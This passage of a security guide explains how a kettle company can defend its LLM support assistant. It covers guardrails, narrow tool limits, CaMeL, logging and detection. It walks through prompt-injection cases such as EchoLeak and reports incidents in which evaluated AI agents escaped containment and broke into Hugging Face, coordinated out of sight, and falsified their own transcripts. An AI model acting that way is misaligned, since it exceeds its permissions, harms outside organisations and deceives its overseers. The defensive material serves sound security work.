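
Most of the support for these practices comes from recommendations rather than measurements. RAND says that least privilege "helps reduce the likelihood" of theft and tampering, and that attacking one's own system helps to find weaknesses, but it doesn't give a measured reduction for either. DZone gives no figures for its advice on prompt tests. Both sets of recommendations make sense as engineering advice, because a test that finds a working attack gives the company a chance to fix the weakness before a customer finds it.

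The closest evidence of an observed effect comes from the March attack on LiteLLM. The malicious packages did not reach customers who ran its official software image, because that image pinned its components to specific versions. This evidence is LiteLLM's own account of one incident, and it compares two ways of installing the software rather than two pipelines. In October the images themselves were malicious, and customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

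The October attack is weak evidence against the new pipeline controls. LiteLLM had improved its pipeline and still published malware seven months later. But the controls may have stopped other attacks in the meantime, and the attacker succeeded partly because the team had left a leaked key active and relaxed a rule.

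## Filtering text and limiting what the application can do

The support assistant can pass every release gate and still face an attack that nobody tested. The kettle company has two kinds of defence at runtime. Guardrails inspect text and block whatever looks like an attack. Limits, written in ordinary code, restrict what the assistant can do even if an attacker fools the model. The company needs the limits more, because guardrails depend mostly on wording, which an attacker can keep changing.

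### How guardrails work and where they sit

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule, such as blocking messages over 5,000 characters or replies that contain a card number. It adds almost no delay and always gives the same result for the same input, but an attacker can often get around it by rephrasing.

A trained classifier gives each text a score, and the application blocks texts that score above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless texts from ordinary customers.

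A second language model can act as a judge, following written instructions to decide, for example, whether a retrieved passage gives the assistant orders. A judge can take context into account, but it is slower and may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection. *SoK* (2025), a study of guardrails against jailbreaks, tested 203 injection samples on guardrails built from language models. The samples did not divert the guardrails from their task, but the guardrails' ability to filter out injections was "modest at best". A guardrail designed to recognise harmful content may miss a polite instruction to issue a refund.

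A format check compares the model's output with a fixed structure. It would reject a refund request with no order number but accept a well-formed request for a refund the customer should not get.

All four kinds can work at several points in a request:

| Point in the request | What a guardrail can look for | What it cannot stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Typed injections, excessive length | Instructions hidden in documents |
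| The search returns passages | Text that addresses the model instead of a reader | False but ordinary-looking policy text |
| The model requests a tool call | Missing fields, impossible values | A valid request made for the wrong reason |
| The reply is ready | Other customers' data, web links | Harm that a tool call has already done |

A firewall between the customers and the application filters text at only the first and last of these points. It would not filter a line hidden in a supplier's PDF, because the application retrieves that text after the customer's message has passed the firewall.

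A small classifier adds little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its guardrail, although the same model took 32.75 milliseconds in a different server set-up. A vendor's figure is therefore a poor guide to the delay on a customer's own machines. The delay from checking replies can be more noticeable, because the application has to hold back the text until the check finishes instead of showing each word as the model produces it.

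### What recent tests found

Published tests rarely measure the same thing. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* covers prompt injection, while *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models on unsafe content. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tests whether a guardrail can recognise violations in the field where it will be used, before and after its makers tuned it for that field.

| Guardrail | What it had to catch | Missed | Harmless requests blocked |
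|---|---|---|---|
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | Prompt injections in English | 12% | The set contained only attacks |
| PolyGuard-8B, in *TRACE* | Unsafe prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Model without tuning, in *COGNIT-Guard* | Violations in one field | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| Model with tuning, in *COGNIT-Guard* | The same violations | 1.5% | 0.4% |

If customers send the kettle company 2,000 harmless messages a day, a guardrail that blocks 9.1% of them would turn away about 182, and one that blocks 0.4% would turn away about eight. PolyGuard-8B was one of the better-balanced models in *TRACE*. Others, including the ShieldGemma series, blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content.

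Results can also differ greatly between languages. The guardrail that missed 12% of English injections missed 4 of 4,417 Russian ones. Its makers ran this test themselves, as did the makers of the tuned model in the last row, so both sets of results need independent confirmation.

Tuning probably improved the results so much because the untuned model in *COGNIT-Guard* kept giving high risk scores to harmless questions that contained sensitive words. Customers often send a support desk such questions, for instance when they want to report a fraudulent charge or ask whether a burnt-out kettle is dangerous.

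### Testing a vendor's guardrail on the company's own traffic

The company should therefore test a guardrail on its own messages before buying it. The numbers below are suggestions for a company of this size.

1. Write down what would count as a pass, such as at most 0.5% of harmless messages blocked, at least 80% of attacks caught, and a delay under 100 milliseconds for 95% of messages.
2. Draw 2,000 past messages at random and have a person confirm that they are harmless. Add a separate set of 200 difficult but harmless ones, such as angry complaints, pasted e-mails and questions about fraud. Remove names and order numbers if the text will go to the vendor's servers.
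3. Prepare 200 attacks, half of them typed by a customer and half hidden in documents, tickets and order notes. Write some of them from scratch, since the vendor may have trained the product on public examples.
4. Run everything through the test copy of the assistant, first without the guardrail and then with it. Use the fake refund service to see which attacks lead to a refund request. An attack that the model ignores anyway shows little about how much protection the guardrail adds.
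5. Give a tester a day to reword the attacks that the guardrail caught, and count how many of them then get through.
6. Measure the delay at the busiest hour. Then make the guardrail unavailable and check whether the application blocks everything or lets everything pass.
7. Let the guardrail run on live traffic for two weeks without blocking anything, and read every message it would have blocked.
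8. Repeat the test when the vendor updates the product or the company changes the threshold.

Suppose the guardrail blocks 14 of the 2,000 random messages. Its block rate is 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.2%, so it misses the target in this sample but might meet it in the long run. If it catches 170 of the 200 attacks, its catch rate is 85%, with an interval of about 79% to 89%. That rate describes only the attacks in the test. The result of the fifth step better indicates how the guardrail would perform against a determined attacker.

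To compare two products, the company should set their thresholds so that both block the same share of harmless messages. Otherwise one product can look better at detecting attacks just because it blocks more of everything. As with the scanners for model files, even a good product will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare.

### Why filters are still worth having

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had shown rates near zero. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had made a similar point in April 2025 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. He argued that a filter that stops 99% of attacks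 fails as a security measure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

Defenders of filters can reply that most attackers are not so persistent. Many will copy a prompt from a forum, and a filter that stops 88% of those attacks leaves the company with 12 of every 100 to deal with. Blocked messages also serve as warnings. If one account triggers the guardrail fifteen times in an hour, someone can look at that account before an attempt succeeds.

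Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attackers. A filter reduces the number of attacks that reach the model but doesn't limit the damage from those that do. Two filters that each miss 12% of attacks would together miss 1.4% if their errors were unrelated, but filters trained on the same public attacks probably miss many of the same new ones, so adding a second filter helps less than that figure suggests.

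Adding a filter also takes less work than redesigning an application. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues for a filter called the Sanitizer. On the median task in the paper's tests, it used about half as many input tokens as an undefended agent, but 2.67 times as many output tokens. The paper claims that the Sanitizer was at least as secure as CaMeL, a more elaborate design described below. That comparison does not show how well the Sanitizer would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

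### Limits that hold when an attacker fools the model

In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or fall for a trick, and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. For the support assistant, these controls could be:

| Limit | How it works in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Narrow tools | The refund function accepts an order number but no amount or bank account. The refund service looks up the price and pays the original card. |
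| The user's own permissions | Order lookups run under the customer's login, so another customer's order number returns nothing. |
| Approval for costly actions | A refund above 100 euros waits for a colleague. |
| Isolation | The model runs in a program that holds no payment credentials and cannot open the order database. |
| Control of outgoing connections | The model server can reach only the application, and the chat page loads images only from the company's own site. |
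| Spending caps | The refund service pays at most 20 automatic refunds a day, and each customer has a daily allowance of tokens. |
| No secrets in the prompt | The payment key stays in the refund service, where no wording can extract it. |
| Safe handling of output | The chat page displays replies as plain text and never runs code in them. |

Narrowing the refund function probably gives the most protection for the effort. If the function has no field for the amount, an injected instruction can't change it, and nobody has to write a rule to detect suspicious amounts. Partial refunds would then need a separate function or a colleague to handle them.

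When an assistant uses one database account that can read every order, it relies on the model to look up the right one. If each lookup instead uses the customer's login, the database restricts access, so even a manipulated model can show customers only their own orders.

Approval works only if the colleague reads the requests. Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions start saying yes to everything. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading unrestricted data needs only a basic check, and changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they rely on untrusted text. Irreversible or external actions need all the checks and a stronger form of approval. The approval screen should show the order date and price from the database rather than the model's summary, because an attacker who controlled the model's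 wording could also mislead the colleague.

These limits are easier to test than a guardrail, because the company doesn't have to fool the model first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its permission system by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if the attack had already worked. The company could do the same by sending the refund service a request for another customer's order. It should confirm that the request succeeds when the limit is off, since some inserted calls in *Bounded Agents* failed for unrelated reasons, such as missing data.

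None of this prevents a wrong answer. An attacker could still make the assistant misstate the returns policy, insult a customer or reveal its system prompt.

### EchoLeak

The security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's e-mails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack combined several ordinary features. An outsider sent an e-mail containing instructions, which Copilot later retrieved as background for its work. Copilot followed the instructions, collected other data it was allowed to read, and put that data into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click on anything.

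Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and knew of no attacks on customers.

Strict control of outgoing connections would have contained EchoLeak. Copilot's page already had a list of approved addresses, but the attack got around it through an approved Microsoft service that forwarded the request. To prevent this, the list would have had to exclude any address that forwards requests elsewhere, or the page would have had to stop loading outside content automatically. The injection would still have worked and Copilot would still have collected the data, but the data could not have reached the attacker by this route. Giving Copilot access to less data would also have reduced the damage, but an assistant needs to read company documents to be of much use.

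*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which the assistant hid data in a link and the data leaked if the user clicked it. Amazon fixed a similar leak in Q for Business by no longer displaying links, but this stops only leaks that go through the user's screen. In the later ShadowLeak case, OpenAI's research assistant sent the request containing the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and network might have shown no trace of it. A company that uses a hosted agent has to rely on the vendor to restrict such connections.

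### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to limit the effect of an injection through the structure of the application. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model plans tool calls without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

On a refund request, a CaMeL version of the support assistant would work roughly as follows. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program:

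```
order = find_order(customer_login)
policy = search_documents("damaged goods")
allowed = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does this policy allow a refund for this order?",
    policy, order, answer="yes or no")
if allowed == "yes":
    issue_refund(order.number)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program before it has seen the order or the policy.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, call these tags capabilities.
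3. The search returns the policy, which the interpreter tags as untrusted because suppliers and customers can add text to the collection.
4. The quarantined model reads the policy and returns "yes" or "no". The interpreter tags this answer as untrusted too, because it depends on the policy.
5. Before the refund, the interpreter runs a rule that the company's developers have written. The rule examines the function, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

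Suppose the policy contains a hidden instruction to look up other customers' orders and refund them. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it can't call functions. The program has no step for other orders, and the injection can't add one.

The tags address a problem that the two models alone don't solve, which is that an injected instruction can still change the data the program uses. In Willison's example, the quarantined model extracts an e-mail address from a message, and the program sends something to that address. An injected instruction can replace the address without changing the program. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted message and could refuse to send or ask the user first.

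An injection could still change the answer in the refund program from "no" to "yes". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks one of the paths already in the program. The refund service therefore has to check the thirty-day limit itself.

A more basic problem for the support assistant is that CaMeL assumes the user's own message is harmless, as Tallam and Miller point out. That makes sense for an office assistant, whose user has little reason to attack their own mailbox, but the kettle company has to expect some customers to try. A customer could type an injection directly into the message that the privileged model uses to write its program. The company could avoid this by having its developers write one fixed program for each common request and treating the customer's message as untrusted data. This would make the assistant less flexible,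 but a support desk probably needs only a dozen such programs.

### What CaMeL costs

Assessments of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping "comparable task performance". Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, but this figure dates from July 2025 and may not apply to the current version. Their citation for it also leads to a different paper.

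Later tests by other researchers found a larger loss in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted copy of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The choice of model and the adaptation may explain part of the gap, and the researchers had an interest in showing that their own system performed better.

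Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when the data turn out to require one. For example, if a customer's order contains two kettles, an ordinary agent can ask which one is broken, but CaMeL can ask only if the privileged model's program already covers that case.

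The same researchers measured security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction, which can't happen in a single-agent application. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general immunity.

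CaMeL also needs more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. With small models, it used 93,700 tokens per task in *CapLite* (2026), compared with 28,000 without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing programs, regenerating them after errors, and calling the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text.

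Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. This is manageable for an assistant with two tools, but Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules in organisations with hundreds. The rules run only when the program reaches a tool call, so a task can fail after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues propose checking the whole program before it starts.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, so a value can stay marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that even a refused call can leak information if the attacker sees its arguments. Error messages should therefore include only the function's name.

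The design may also be harder to apply to some kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) built a simplified control based on CaMeL's principles for agents that run operating-system commands, and found that it barely changed the success rate of attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

The kettle company probably doesn't need the full CaMeL system. It can apply the main idea by fixing the steps of a refund in code and letting the model that reads documents answer only "yes" or "no".

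### What the Agent Control Standard specifies

A company may get its agent software from one vendor and its guardrails from another. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) gives the two a common way to connect. Its first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide hooks and how developers can enforce safety policies through them. A hook is a point at which the software running the agent pauses and calls another program before continuing. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists hooks for user messages, document retrieval, tool calls, replies and several other events. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors.

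At each hook, the agent's software sends details such as the function, its arguments and the user's identity to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. The standard also covers the format of event records and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.

The company or its vendor has to define which refunds to deny, because ACS does not. That rule could be anything from a fixed limit to a language model acting as judge. The standard is at an early stage. *Agent Control Standard*, a copy of the project's repository, labels version 0.1 a public preview and lists an example agent that supports denying and modifying actions as planned for version 3. Buyers should check which ACS a vendor means, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS.

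The kettle company gains little from ACS for now, since its refund service can already reject a request. The standard would be more useful if the company ran several agents from different vendors and wanted to apply the same rules to all of them.

### A refund request with a hidden instruction

Suppose a customer reports that a 60-euro kettle arrived broken 45 days ago, which is outside the 30-day limit. The search returns a supplier's PDF containing a hidden instruction for the model to refund 500 euros for every damage claim.

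| Step | What guardrails do | What limits do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | They let it through, correctly, because it contains no attack | The login determines which orders the assistant can see |
| The search returns the PDF | A classifier may flag the hidden line, and the application then leaves the passage out | Nothing |
| The model requests a refund | A format check passes, because the request is well formed | The function has no field for an amount, so the model cannot ask for 500 euros |
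| The refund service receives the request | Nothing | The service finds that 45 days have passed and refuses |
| The model writes its reply | A check can compare the reply with the refund service's record | The application can write the confirmation itself, using that record |

If the classifier catches the hidden line, the company avoids the problem and learns that someone has tampered with a supplier's document. If the classifier misses it, the company still loses no money, but the assistant might falsely tell the customer that 500 euros are on the way. The refund service can't prevent that, so the application should take any statement about a payment from the refund service's record, not from the model.

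If the kettle had arrived only ten days ago, the service would have paid 60 euros, the amount the policy allows for a broken kettle. The guardrails and limits can't verify that the kettle is broken, so the company might ask the customer to send a photo or return the kettle.

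## Detecting attacks and misbehaviour in production

In the last example, the refund service blocked the late refund, but the supplier's PDF is still in the document collection, and another customer's question may retrieve it. The kettle company will find the PDF only if the support assistant logs what happened and somebody reads the log in time.

### What to record for each request

An ordinary web server log shows when a request arrived and whether the server answered it. While a model followed an attacker's instructions, such a log would show nothing but successful requests. To work out afterwards why the model requested a refund, an investigator needs more:

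| What to record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, request number and a code for the customer | 14:02, request 5518, customer K-3071 | Putting one customer's requests together |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and chat template | Adapter e81f…, prompt version 42 | Checking whether the trouble began with a release |
| Retrieved passages and their document versions | Supplier PDF 118, version 3, page 4 | Finding every conversation that used a malicious document |
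| Tool calls with arguments and results | Refund for order 20417, refused after 45 days | Seeing what the model tried to do |
| Permissions used | The customer's login, no approval by a colleague | Finding access under the wrong account |
| Guardrail results | Injection score 0.31, passed | Finding attacks that scored just below the threshold |
| Tokens, cost and time taken | 3,100 tokens in, 240 out, 3.8 seconds | Finding misuse of the model server |
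| Outgoing connections | Destination, amount of data, allowed or refused | Finding leaks |

The programs that carry out the actions should write these records, because a transcript of the model's own session can be wrong. The research organisation METR examined transcripts from the break-in at Hugging Face described below. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. If the refund service keeps its own log, an investigator can compare it with the transcript.

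The record should also include a hash of the finished prompt. An engineer can then rebuild the prompt from the recorded versions and passages and compare hashes. If they differ, something else changed the text, such as a malicious chat template that added an instruction.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for logs, measurements and traces. A trace follows one request through several programs and consists of spans, one for each step. A simplified trace of the late refund might look like this:

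```
invoke_agent support_assistant     3.8 s
  retrieval company_documents      0.2 s
  chat support-model               1.1 s
  execute_tool find_order          0.1 s
  chat support-model               0.9 s
  execute_tool issue_refund        0.1 s   refused
  chat support-model               1.4 s
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions specify standard names for the data in traces, so that a monitoring product can read traces from different applications. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a call to a model after the operation and the model. *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* specifies names for measurements such as token use and duration, which are useful for cost alerts. A company has to add its own fields for information particular to its business, such as refund limits and approvals.

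The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists recent additions, including details of tool calls in version 1.38 and a span for document retrieval in version 1.40. The conventions' official status is "Development", the first of three stages, followed by "Release Candidate" and "Stable". In May 2026, Greptime found no public date for a stable version. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

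Renaming a field can disable an alert without anyone noticing. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so after an update, a rule that searches for the old name would find nothing and raise no error. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing tools should keep using the older names until a user opts in to the new ones, so two programs in the same company may use different names. The kettle company should use the same version of the conventions in all its programs and test each alert daily with a harmless event that should trigger it.

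### The logs as a privacy risk

Finding the cause of a language model's bad answer usually requires the actual prompt and reply, as the monitoring vendor OpenObserve points out. By contrast, a programmer can usually repair a slow database query without reading the customers' data. Investigating a prompt injection also usually requires the text. The company therefore can't just leave prompts and replies out of its log, but a complete log would put every customer's complaints, addresses and order numbers in one place.

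The company could keep two logs. The first, kept for a year, would contain the fields in the table but no conversations. It would still need protection, since tool arguments include order numbers. The second would hold encrypted prompts and replies for 30 days. Only two named people could open it, and the system would record each time they did. A filter should remove passwords and access keys from both logs, since these have ended up in such records before, as LiteLLM found in March.

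The customer code in the first log should be a hash of the customer number calculated with a secret key. If it were a plain hash, an employee could identify someone by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. The key prevents this as long as the employee doesn't have it.

### What each kind of detector catches and misses

A fixed rule describes something that should never happen and raises an alert when it does. For the support assistant, that could be a refund request with no order lookup before it, or a connection from the model server to anything except the application. Such rules need few resources to run, and the person who gets the alert can see at once what triggered it. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules already cover the types of behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion, such as credential theft and movement between servers, but it gives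 no error rates. A rule misses any sequence its author didn't think of, as well as attacks made up of permitted steps, such as a customer lying about a broken kettle to get a refund.

A statistical detector compares current activity with a normal level, such as the tokens each customer uses, the cost of a conversation or the amount of data leaving a server. It can reveal an attack that nobody has described, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change. The LiteLLM fault that doubled or tripled some teams' spending would have set off a cost alert, and so would a recall of a faulty kettle, though neither is an attack. A patient attacker can avoid detection by staying within the normal range. The detector may also miss an attack that was already under way when the company measured that range, because the measurements include the attacker's activity.

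The company can also have a second language model review the transcripts. It may detect a series of permitted tool calls that is unrelated to the customer's request, which is hard to write a rule for. It can also review the first model's written reasoning, which is useful but fallible because it can omit what actually led to an action.

There is little evidence on how accurate these reviewers are. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". One of its classifiers was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to deceive the test's scoring from attempts to alter logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face both credit AI reviewers with good results but give no false positive rates. As a rough comparison, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers when judging jailbreaks in *JailbreakBench*. At that rate, a reviewer reading 500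 harmless conversations a day would raise 50 false alarms and, as with the scanners for model files, real attacks would be a tiny share of the total.

A prompt injection can also manipulate the reviewer, so the reviewer should have no tools and should not be able to cancel an alert from a fixed rule.

| Event in the support assistant | Fixed rule | Statistical detector | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
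| The model requests another customer's order | Catches it | Catches it only if it happens often | Probably catches it |
| One account sends 400 long messages in an hour | Catches it if someone set a limit | Catches it | May see nothing wrong with any one conversation |
| A hidden instruction makes the model misstate the returns policy | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it, if it can also see the correct policy |
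| A customer falsely claims that a kettle is broken | Misses it | Misses a single case | Usually misses it |

### An alert for refused refunds

Requests that the refund service refuses are a good signal for the support assistant. They show that the model tried to do something the rules forbid, however the attacker worded the instruction. The alert could be:

*Call the person on duty if the refund service refuses requests for four or more different orders within one clock hour.*

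Counting different orders prevents a false alarm when the model repeats the same failed request. The threshold depends on how many refusals are normal. Suppose the model sometimes miscounts the days since delivery, and this causes six refusals a day, or λ = 0.25 an hour. If they occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of *k* or more in an hour:

P(*k* or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

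For *k* = 4 this is about 0.00013. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company would expect about one false alarm a year. Most customers write during the day, however, and the last column assumes that all six refusals fall within the same twelve hours:

| Refusals in an hour that trigger the alert | False alarms a year, even spread | False alarms a year, daytime only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 232 | 395 |
| 3 | 19 | 63 |
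| 4 | 1 | 8 |

Eight false calls a year are tolerable, but people would probably learn to ignore the alert if there were 63. The company should replace the six refusals with its own figure after a few weeks of operation.

When the alert goes off, the recorded fields help find the cause. If all four requests retrieved the same page of supplier PDF 118, the document is the likely cause. Four requests from the same login suggest a dishonest customer or a stolen account. If the refusals began right after prompt version 42 went live, the company's own change may have caused them.

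An attacker can avoid the alert by staying at three refused requests an hour, but gets no money from those requests. The more serious gap is that the alert misses fraudulent refunds that meet all the rules. These requests aren't refused, so only the daily limits restrict the loss.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

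Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several signals revealed the attack. That correlation came late, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026). Several security systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity or connected them in time. One difficulty was the number of failed attempts. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path "was hidden inside the noise" they generated.

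The attack ran over a weekend. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. Hugging Face closed the route the attackers had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers. According to SANS, a security training organisation, it rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

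Hugging Face's investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models through an API, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own servers. This also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. The kettle company could choose and test a model for analysing attack logs before an incident.

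OpenAI's technical report describes three alerts on its side, two of them before the break-in:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for services that respond on a network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made an internal package server unavailable | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
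| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity services | Responders investigated, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these early signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The detector worked on 27 June and the responders identified the right evaluation, but the run continued. By 5 July the activity was so heavy that it had caused an outage. Around late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or see its significance.

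OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another company's service and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf also dates the first contact about the cause to around 20 July, in a Reuters story carried by Republic World as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

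OpenAI then disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all workloads using the internal model family.

OpenAI now has language models review agents' reasoning and actions, and claims that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how often the system raises false alarms. An earlier alert would also have helped little if the responders had again let the run continue. A new escalation rule addresses this problem more directly. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

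### How long detection took

Two other cases took longer to come to light. OpenAI learned in August that its AI had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes those breaches to a miscommunication that left the models with internet access.

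| Incident | Start | End of the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July, network access cut off | About 2 days |
| The same intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July, link to its agents found | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, OpenAI learned of it | 44 to 74 days |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | April | 30 July, public disclosure | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

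The last delay includes the time between discovery and disclosure, so Anthropic knew sooner. But the longer delays mean that if the kettle company deletes all conversations after 30 days, it may have no text left by the time it hears of an attack. It could extend that period for conversations that triggered an alert and for a small random sample of the rest, and rely on the one-year log for everything else.

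### Responding to an attack on the support assistant

The person on duty should be able to switch off automatic refunds without asking anyone. A false alarm costs very little. With at most 20 automatic refunds a day, half an hour without them delays fewer than one refund on average. It therefore makes sense to switch them off first and investigate afterwards, in this order:

1. Stop the tool calls. The refund service and the order database should reject every request from the assistant. Changing the system prompt is not enough, because the attacker may control what the model does with it. Customers can still leave a message for a colleague.
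2. Revoke the credentials the assistant uses, including its database account and its access to the refund service, and end all open customer sessions. If the attacker may have reached the refund service itself, the payment key has to go too.
3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the prompts, the document collection and the server's disk to storage that the assistant's accounts cannot change, and suspend the automatic deletion of conversations.
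4. Restore a known version on a newly built server.
5. Inform the people affected.

The fourth step has to cover everything that shapes the assistant's behaviour. If the company restores the model and the code but keeps the current document collection, the malicious PDF will still be in it. The engineer should restore a version of the collection from before the PDF arrived, add the attack to the release tests and switch refunds back on only when the assistant passes them.

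The logs determine how precise the fifth step can be. If they show which conversations retrieved the PDF and which orders the model looked up, the company can write to the affected customers; otherwise it may have to warn everyone. When personal data has leaked, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives a company 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authorities, so it may have to report before the investigation is complete. The company should also contact the supplier, whose systems an attacker may have entered, and any customer the assistant wrongly told to expect 500 euros.

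## Detecting changes in the model's behaviour over time

The alerts described so far respond to events that last seconds or hours. Some problems show up only over weeks, such as the support assistant gradually refusing more of the refunds it should grant. Drift is this kind of slow change in a deployed model's behaviour or its inputs.

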